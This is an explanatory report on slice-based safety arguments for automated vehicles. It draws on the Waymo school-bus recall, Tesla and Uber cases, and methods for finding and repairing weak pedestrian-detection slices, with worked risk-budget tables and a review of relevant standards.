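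The official documents allow a fairly exact timeline:

- August 20, 2025: Waymo releases the first version of the software that the recall later covers.
- September 22: A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the bus has retracted its stop arm. Waymo's own monitoring finds the incident, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the document that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).
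- October 17: NHTSA opens an investigation.
- November 5 to 17: Waymo installs a new version in the affected cars.
- December 1: Another car passes a bus in Austin.
- December 10: Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles.
- January 12, 2026: A further incident in Austin leads to an investigation by the NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, which looks for causes and recommends changes but can't order a recall.

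The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials in Austin knew of at least three passings after the update. The regulator later began to examine whether the update was adequate.

The car probably detected the bus on September 22, since it slowed down for it and Waymo acknowledged a flaw that made cars slow or stop for a bus and then proceed incorrectly. Perception may still have been at fault, for example if the network lost track of the stop arm or misread it. Or the planning software may have had the right information but let the car proceed too early. Which of these happened is not public.

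A long-run average also makes a fault in a new software version harder to see, because it includes all the good miles that earlier versions drove. The 271 million miles combine many versions, and the versions covered by the recall were in use for only about three months.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools, which was essentially the fourth option from the roadworks example, but Waymo refused. If the pause had affected 1% of Waymo's miles, it would have given up roughly 1% of the safety benefit until engineers fixed the problem. Koopman and Widen's standard supports the district, because the failure kept recurring and put children at risk. Kalra and Groves's reasoning is a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but a weak one against a small, temporary restriction.

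### How US law treats a repeated defect

A manufacturer can't avoid a recall in the United States by showing that its cars are safe on average. According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, NHTSA acts on two grounds. The first is that a vehicle fails a federal safety standard. These standards mostly consist of specific tests for conventional equipment. The second is a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, which in practice means a behaviour, design flaw or other problem that NHTSA can link to a pattern of harmful events. Koopman and Widen note that the agency has not historically considered the net balance of risks for the whole vehicle.

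The principle is much older than automated driving. In 1975, in a case about truck wheels made by General Motors, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. The court counted any number that was more than trivial as significant, so most of the wheels did not have to fail. Excellent brakes do not make up for faulty airbags, and by the same logic a robotaxi's record of avoiding pedestrians elsewhere does not make up for mistakes around school buses.

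This is close to treating each weak slice separately. It also resembles ordinary practice under ISO 26262. According to Koopman and Widen, manufacturers following that standard usually make sure that no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks of the whole vehicle, though UL 4600 strongly recommends it. A company that checks only individual hazards could miss many small risks that add up to a dangerous total, while one that looks only at the total could overlook a single bad hazard.

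But a recall only requires the manufacturer to report the defect and fix it, which for software can mean sending an update to the cars. Waymo had finished updating its fleet more than three weeks before it filed the recall, and its cars kept running throughout. So the law can require a company to repair a recurring fault without deciding whether its cars should be on the road. Someone who accepts Kalra and Groves's argument for early deployment can therefore support the recall without contradiction.

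American law also works mostly after the fact. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no regulator has to approve a new model before it goes on sale. Europe requires approval beforehand, so the German commission was writing about whether to grant a licence, whereas NHTSA usually deals with cars already on the road. If a weak subset is too rare to have produced a pattern of incidents yet, American regulators will probably not hear about it unless the company finds and reports it.

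### Tesla's recalls and reduced visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a human has to supervise, has led to several such cases. In the simplest one, Tesla had programmed cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which is illegal. NHTSA treated this as a safety defect, and Tesla recalled the software in 2022. The planning software had worked as its designers intended, and no error in perception or prediction was involved.

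Collisions with emergency vehicles are closer to a systematic weakness. According to Koopman and Widen's summary of the investigation, there were at least 14 crashes, with 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall was based on the pattern of crashes rather than on a specific fault that engineers could reproduce. In all of them, drivers could use the software in conditions it was not designed for, and the car did too little to keep them attentive. The recall could go ahead without anyone first establishing whether the cars failed to detect the emergency vehicles or detected them and failed to brake.

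In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the software that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the software could detect reduced visibility and respond properly. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, so four crashes would barely change any fleet-wide average, but they were notable because they all happened in reduced visibility.

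The poor visibility suggests a perception failure, since Tesla relies on cameras and glare can completely hide a person from a camera. But a car that detects poor visibility can still slow down or hand over to the driver in good time. If it does neither, better pedestrian detection would fix only part of the problem. When NHTSA opened the investigation, it had not established which component was at fault. The supervising drivers had also failed to prevent the crashes.

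### Uber's crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. It was the first pedestrian death involving an automated test car. Koopman and Widen observe that it came well before a death would be expected at the rate of human drivers. One crash is weak evidence about an average death rate, but the NTSB's 2019 report on it is valuable because it explains in detail how the software failed.

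The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then alternately as an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it didn't recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When it determined that a collision was imminent, about 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms.

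Perception, prediction and planning therefore all failed, and the safety driver, the last safeguard, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly and supervising its drivers too little.

A person pushing a bicycle across a road where there is no crosswalk is an easy case to specify, and it is common enough on real streets. Nobody could have used positive risk balance to judge Uber's car in 2018, because the fleet had driven far too few miles to compare it with human drivers. An engineer who tested the whole system on this case could have found the problem without that comparison.

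A test of detection alone might have missed this problem, since the sensors detected Herzberg in time. Such a test might also have missed the problem in a later robotaxi crash that Koopman and Widen describe, in which a car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car's tracking software followed the front half of the bus and ignored the rear, but a count of detected objects would have scored the rear half as a success because the car had detected both halves.

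## Repairing a weakness and stating it in the safety case

A developer who finds a weakness before it hurts anyone can repair the network or change the rest of the car instead. Partly hidden pedestrians at night are a good example for comparing these options, because darkness and occlusion both make people harder to detect but need different remedies. The safety case must change too, because a claim about average performance can be true while the weakness remains.

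### More images of the weak slice

The obvious repair is to train on more images of the people the detector misses. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested this at night in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*. They started with a specialist pedestrian detector from the Pedestron toolkit and the general-purpose detector YOLO26, both trained on daytime street photographs. They then used an image generator to turn 4,266 daytime scenes into night scenes. The pedestrians were meant to stay in place so that the daytime bounding boxes could serve as labels. They trained each detector further on these images, with or without some real night photographs.

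The table gives the log-average miss rate for occluded pedestrians. Testers measure the miss rate at nine confidence thresholds, which produce between one false box per hundred images and one per image, and take the geometric mean of the nine rates.

| Further training | Test images | Pedestron | YOLO26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day | 24% | 22% |
| None | Night | 31% | 36% |
| Synthetic night images | Night | 25% | 33% |
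| Synthetic, plus about 213 real night images | Night | 25% | 31% |
| Synthetic, plus about 853 real night images | Night | 23% | Not reported |
| All 4,000 real night images | Night | 22% | 28% |

So more night images help, and synthetic ones can replace many of the real ones for Pedestron. It is unclear how many, because George and colleagues did not train a detector on the 853 real images alone. The rates are also rounded to whole percentages and have no confidence intervals, so the difference between 23% and 22% may not be meaningful.

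The extra training barely changed how much worse Pedestron did on occluded pedestrians. Before it, the detector's miss rate for occluded pedestrians at night was 1.55 times its rate for all pedestrians at night, and after training on all the real night images it was 1.57 times. The miss rate at night fell overall, and by about the same proportion for occluded pedestrians. One would expect this if the detector had seen too few dark images, since more of them would help it detect people in the dark but wouldn't reveal the part of a person that a parked van hides.

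*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) reports a similar benefit in aviation. Synthetic night images greatly improved runway detection at night. Even a network trained only on synthetic images did far better at night than one trained only on real images. In ordinary daylight, synthetic images helped only when combined with real ones.

Bad synthetic images can make a weakness worse. When George and colleagues trained Pedestron with images from InstructPix2Pix, a general image editor they hadn't adapted, its miss rate for occluded pedestrians at night rose from 31% to 46%. Adding the 853 real images only brought it back to 31%. The editor distorted some pedestrians, and it also shrank the images to less than a third of their original width, which probably hurt too. A developer also can't judge synthetic training data by how much it looks like night. A third generator, CycleGAN-Turbo,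 produced images that were statistically much closer to real night scenes than InstructPix2Pix's, but without real images it left the miss rate for occluded pedestrians at 31%.

Synthetically darkened images are also useful for testing. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) darken raw camera data while reproducing the sensor's noise, then measure how well a detector finds people as the light level changes. A safety case could use the resulting curve to state the light level below which the detector is no longer good enough. The detector scored about the same on their real and synthetic images, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it misses the same people in both.

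### Training for the worst group

Without new images, developers can still make the existing ones count differently. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the objective for *G* groups as

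minimise over *f* the maximum over λ of λ₁*L*₁(*f*) + … + λ_G*L*_G(*f*)

Here *f* is the network, *L*₁ is its average loss on the first group, and the weights λ are any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A weighted average can't be larger than its largest term, so the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm shifts weight gradually. After each batch of images, it increases the weights of groups with high losses, then updates the network using the new weights.

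*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) found that training to reduce the worst group's loss fails when applied to a large network without further changes. Such a network can fit every training example, so its training loss is close to zero in all groups and there is no worst group left to improve. It still performs badly on the weak group in new data. Combining the method with strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training data so closely, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

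Part of that gain doesn't need a special objective. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2021) found that balancing the training data works about as well. The benchmarks are very unbalanced. In one, a set of bird photographs, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) shows that results depend heavily on the choice of groups. In its experiments, methods that reweight the data did better when the groups were defined by the correct label as well as the attribute. This is hard to apply to a pedestrian detector, because false boxes have no age or occlusion level. If training gives more weight to hidden people at night and none to false boxes at night, the detector may learn to report people in dark gaps between parked cars where there are none. One photograph can also contain pedestrians from several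 groups, so developers would have to weight objects instead of images. All the gains above come from classification, so they are poor evidence of how much a detector would improve.

Protecting the worst group can also cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose hidden people at night are 1% of pedestrians. Network A misses 60% of them and 2% of other pedestrians, while network B misses 30% and 4%. Group DRO would select B. But among 10,000 pedestrians, A misses 258 and B misses 426, because B finds 30 more hidden people but misses 198 more of the other pedestrians. A better aim for a safety case is to minimise expected harm while keeping each group's miss rate below a limit.

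### When the repair creates another weakness

Networks often rely on shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in training but may not on the road. Removing one shortcut can make things worse for people it happened to help. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains it with a simple linear model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence.

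A hypothetical detector gives a visible body shape 1 point. It adds 2 points for good light and subtracts 2 for darkness. It also adds 2 points if the person is on the pavement and subtracts 2 if they are on the road. It reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero.

| Pedestrian | Before the repair | Pavement shortcut removed | Both shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit, on the pavement | 5, found | 3, found | 1, found |
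| Lit, on the road | 1, found | 3, found | 1, found |
| Dark, on the pavement | 1, found | −1, missed | 1, found |
| Dark, on the road | −3, missed | −1, missed | 1, found |

After the first repair, the detector still misses the people it missed before, and it now also misses people on dark pavements, because the pavement had been making up for the darkness. Alavi proves that in this model, performance on the worst group never falls as developers remove more shortcuts, but performance on individual groups can. In simulations of the model, 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred, but only 35% did when developers edited just half of the training images, because the old shortcut kept some of its weight. Deep networks that classify images showed the same pattern, though a street detector should not be expected to follow the model's predictions so closely.

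*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) also accepts that removing some shortcuts can increase reliance on others, but attributes this mainly to a failure to find them all. If developers identify every shortcut, its method can suppress them together. The same applies to the table above, but developers rarely know that their list is complete.

The model also gives a limit on faulty edits in training. An edit is faulty if it changes the evidence for the right answer but keeps the old label, like a synthetic night image in which the pedestrian has disappeared but the box remains. If the genuine evidence agrees with the label 95% of the time and two untreated shortcuts each agree 80% of the time, then by Alavi's formula faulty edits must stay below about 1% for the network to get every group right. With only one untreated shortcut, the limit rises to about 17%. So developers need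 to check synthetic images most carefully at the start, when the network has the most shortcuts left.

Comparing averages before and after a repair can miss new weaknesses. Suppose a detector missed 200 pedestrians in a test set and misses 170 after retraining. It may now detect 90 of those 200 but miss 60 pedestrians it used to detect. If 15 of the 60 losses but only three of the 90 gains are children in daylight, the detector has probably become worse at detecting them. If gains and losses were equally likely for this group, a split at least this bad would occur about 0.4% of the time. That is strong evidence if the group was chosen beforehand, but weaker if someone picked it out of hundreds of slices afterwards.

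George and colleagues did not test their retrained detectors on daytime images, so they cannot say whether the night training reduced daytime performance. The daytime validation photographs would not have been a fair test, because they were the source of the synthetic night scenes.

### Changing where and how the car drives

Retraining takes time and may not work, but a developer can restrict the operational design domain immediately. The restriction has to use something the car can measure or look up, such as darkness or streets with parked cars, because people the car hasn't detected can't trigger it.

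Excluding all night driving would remove the slice, but it would also rule out a large share of the car's driving, and more people would die if human drivers are more dangerous at night than the automated car. Excluding only dark streets with kerbside parking rules out much less driving, but it works only if the map is right. It will fail where a delivery van has stopped on a street without parking spaces, and at dusk if the developers define night by the clock.

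A run-time monitor, software that checks the driving conditions as the car moves, allows a milder response: the car keeps driving but slows down wherever someone could step out unseen. If the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in 21 metres from 50 km/h and in 9 metres from 30 km/h. If a pedestrian first becomes detectable 12 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, while the faster one hits them at about 40 km/h. Driving 5 km at the lower speed takes four minutes longer.

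A monitor of this kind is much less effective if it tends to fail where the detector fails. Suppose it recognises 90% of the dangerous places, and slowing down prevents 90% of the harm in the places it recognises. If the detector's misses are spread evenly over all the dangerous places, the monitor prevents 81% of the harm. If half of the misses occur in the 10% of places that the monitor overlooks, perhaps because both use the same underexposed image, it prevents only 45%. A light sensor and a map would be a better basis for deciding when to slow down than another network that uses the same image.

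Other monitors detect unfamiliar inputs instead of a known condition. SMIRK's anomaly check was one of these, and it caused the problem with the construction worker by rejecting correct detections. Such a monitor is less likely to do harm if its alarms make the car more cautious and never cancel a detection.

Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, suggest several measures around the network, including run-time monitors, a conventional checking component, a combination of dissimilar networks, and comparison of the network's output with maps and satellite positioning. They describe these as building blocks and report no measurements of their benefit, so a developer would have to supply figures for the particular vehicle.

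### A second sensor

Lidar provides its own light, so adding it should remove much of the effect of darkness, but a parked van blocks both lidar and cameras. Pedestron missed 31% of occluded pedestrians at night and 24% by day. These figures suggest that a sensor unaffected by darkness, but as limited by occlusion as the camera, would still miss about 24% at night. Using both sensors could reduce misses further if they miss different people, which the developer has to measure.

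The new sensor adds hardware, calibration and maintenance to every car. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car also acts on the false alarms of both. Requiring them to agree solves that problem but removes the benefit for anyone the camera misses. For hidden pedestrians, slowing down next to parked vehicles is the most dependable response available now, because it works even if no sensor can see the person yet. Retraining and lidar can then reduce how often the car needs to slow down.

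### How much repair is enough

Engineers can stop working on a weakness when the remaining risk is below a fixed target, or when it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The ALARP standard requires developers to keep making improvements until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes.

A safety case should claim, in two separate branches, that the network meets its target and that its weaknesses have been reduced as far as is practical, because neither claim is sufficient alone. A network that misreads one stop sign in 200 may be the best that anyone can build and still be too dangerous for a driverless car. A network can also meet its target while leaving a weakness that a week's work would fix.

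The target branch and the ALARP branch need different evidence. For the target, developers need a test set that they have not used for anything else, and a stated level of confidence. To support a miss rate below 0.5% at 95% confidence, they need to test about 600 independent pedestrians without a miss. If they want only one chance in 10,000 of wrongly confirming the target, they need about 1,840. The ALARP branch rests on the development record, which should show what the team tried, what each step gained and why they stopped. This record should include searches for weak slices and comparisons between retrained versions. These are evidence of effort, but the images used in them can no longer serve as independent test data for the target.

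Training Pedestron on all 4,000 real night images gave a miss rate one percentage point lower than training it on synthetic images and 853 real ones. If that difference is real, a developer could hardly call it impracticable to label about 3,100 more photographs. But even the better-trained detector misses 22% of pedestrians, so unless the rest of the car catches nearly all of the people it misses, it would fail the target branch however much effort went into it.

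### Exposure and severity for each slice

The target for each slice has to reflect how often the slice occurs and how bad a miss would be. ISO 26262 has a procedure for this, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers rate a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability by a driver. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies HARA to the five network limitations that Sämann and colleagues listed, from lack of generalisation to lack of efficiency. The paper combines HARA with a procedure from automotive cybersecurity that rates how much damage an attacker could do and how easily.

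Pavlitska and colleagues rate lack of generalisation and lack of robustness as the most critical. For the former, they suggest measures including data augmentation, retraining and detecting unfamiliar inputs, while a low-risk problem such as slow output may need only monitoring. They state that the risk levels are their own judgement and do not come from incident data or a panel of experts. A rating for "lack of generalisation" is also too broad to support a claim about hidden pedestrians at night. The security half of their analysis considers attackers, which slice testing tends to leave out. An attacker who knows of a weak slice can create it on purpose, and then the frequency measured in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often the car will meet it.

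The weights could work as follows for an imaginary city car. A "miss" now means that the whole car fails to react to a pedestrian in time, which is much rarer than a missed box in one frame. One unit of harm is the harm from one ordinary daytime miss, and the developers allow 2,000 units per million encounters.

| Slice | Share of encounters | Harm per miss | Highest miss rate allowed | Harm per million at that rate | Encounters to test, none missed |
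|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, in full view | 80% | 1 | 0.05% | 400 | 6,000 |
| Day, partly hidden | 12% | 2 | 0.2% | 480 | 1,500 |
| Night, in full view | 6% | 2 | 0.2% | 240 | 1,500 |
| Night, partly hidden | 2% | 4 | 0.5% | 400 | 600 |
| Total | 100% | | | 1,520 | 9,600 |

If the car missed 5% of partly hidden people at night instead of 0.5%, and was at the limit everywhere else, its average miss rate would be 0.18%. That would satisfy a claim of "below 0.2%", even though the harm would have risen to 5,120 units, more than twice the budget.

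The last column is for 95% confidence in each limit separately. For 95% confidence that all four limits hold, the developers need about 46% more encounters. The harm weights and the shares are also estimates, and the developers should state their sources in the safety case.

### The two arguments side by side

With these figures, the developers can replace the old argument for the imaginary car line by line.

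| Part of the argument | Based on the average | Based on slices |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The car misses fewer than 0.2% of pedestrians | Each named slice is within its limit, and total harm is below 2,000 units per million encounters |
| Conditions | City streets, day and night | The same, but at most 30 km/h beside parked vehicles at night |
| Evidence | One miss rate on held-out data | Misses, independent pedestrians and upper confidence limit for each slice |
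| Later frames and other sensors | Assumed to catch remaining errors | Joint misses of camera and lidar, measured in each slice |
| Harm | Every miss counts the same | Exposure and severity weights, with their sources |
| Further improvement | Not addressed | Repairs tried, gains and losses by slice, reasons for stopping |
| Gaps | Not stated | For example, "wheelchair users at night: 12 encounters, no miss rate claimed" |
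| After release | Test again after retraining | Field results that would withdraw a claim, and what the car does then |

Developers can often estimate an upper limit on the harm from a gap they state in the safety case. For example, twelve encounters without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of 22%. If wheelchair users at night are one encounter in 10,000 and a miss does 4 units of harm, the gap adds at most 88 units of harm per million encounters at that rate, and the total stays within the budget. The individual wheelchair user may still face a risk that nobody would accept for other pedestrians, so someone has to decide whether to collect more data first or restrict the car until the data is available.

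The last row makes it possible to refute the case. Suppose the fleet records 2,000 encounters with partly hidden people at night. If its miss rate is at the 0.5% limit, it should miss about ten of them, and the chance of 16 or more misses is below 5%. The developers could commit in advance to withdrawing the claim at 16 misses and barring the car from such streets until they have found the cause. If they check every week instead of once, they need a stricter statistical threshold to limit false alarms.

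These misses are hard to count. Engineers can check when the car first reacted to people who become clearly visible later in a recording. But a person whom no sensor ever picked up, and whom the car did not hit, does not appear in the records. Field results can therefore refute a claim more easily than they can confirm it.

### What the standards require

None of the main standards sets the numbers in these tables. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers data in the most detail, requiring developers to plan, check and maintain their data sets through a whole lifecycle and to look for shortcomings that could make the system unsafe. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) stresses two-way links between each AI safety requirement and the data requirements that serve it. For the imaginary car, the limit for hidden people at night should lead to a requirement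 for images of them, and anyone looking at those images should be able to trace them back to that limit.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes nine data properties from ISO/PAS 8800, including completeness, representativeness and independence. Completeness means that all the required data and metadata are present and that they cover the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. No finite data set covers every possible street image, so someone has to decide which divisions of the input space matter and how many examples are enough. Werling and colleagues also point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They say this has not been done for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

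ISO 21448 deals more directly with what nobody has tested. According to Abrecht and colleagues, it requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor cars in the field to check their estimates and find new risks. Developers still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and how to estimate the risk from scenarios they don't know.

UL 4600 requires a justified safety case and, in Pavlitska and colleagues' comparison of standards, is the only document that covers all five network limitations. It also uses safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the case still holds, so field results can overturn a claim. UL 4600 does not prescribe a miss rate for any group. Under AMLAS, developers specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and argue that their data meet the specification. Developers also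 set the thresholds themselves, which is why the 93% used for SMIRK was borrowed from an example in the guidance.

These requirements can change. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. A PAS is a provisional document that ISO must review after three years, so a safety case should name the edition it follows.

### Does a longer list prove anything?

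An obvious objection to the slice argument is that it greatly increases the work, yet however many slices the developers test, the car may still hit someone from a slice that is not on the list. A long record of passed tests could even make reviewers overconfident.

The objection is right about completeness. Thomas and Conrad describe a similar scheme for trains, in which engineers divide the operational design domain into many "micro" domains, write a requirement for each, and check both the training data and the network's performance there. They say this "partially bridges" the gap between a requirement in words and a network's learned parameters. In ordinary software, engineers can separately check for missing tests by measuring how much of the code their tests have run. This measurement is nearly useless for a neural network, because a single random image may run almost all of the network's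 code. Engineers can use a list of conditions instead, but nothing in the network shows when the list is complete.

An argument based on average performance would also miss an unknown slice, and it doesn't show where that gap is. Only the slice argument would have ruled out the imaginary car with the 5% miss rate, and reviewers can also see from it which claims to challenge.

Developers can also keep the average as a check on slices they haven't listed. If the four limits hold and the shares are right, the car misses at most 0.086% of all pedestrians. An unlisted slice with 1% of encounters can then have a miss rate of at most 8.6%. For a slice with 0.1% of encounters, the bound is 86%, which is too high to offer useful protection. Groups that small need their own tests if someone can name them. For groups nobody can name, safety depends on the car driving cautiously and on engineers withdrawing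 a claim when field results contradict it.
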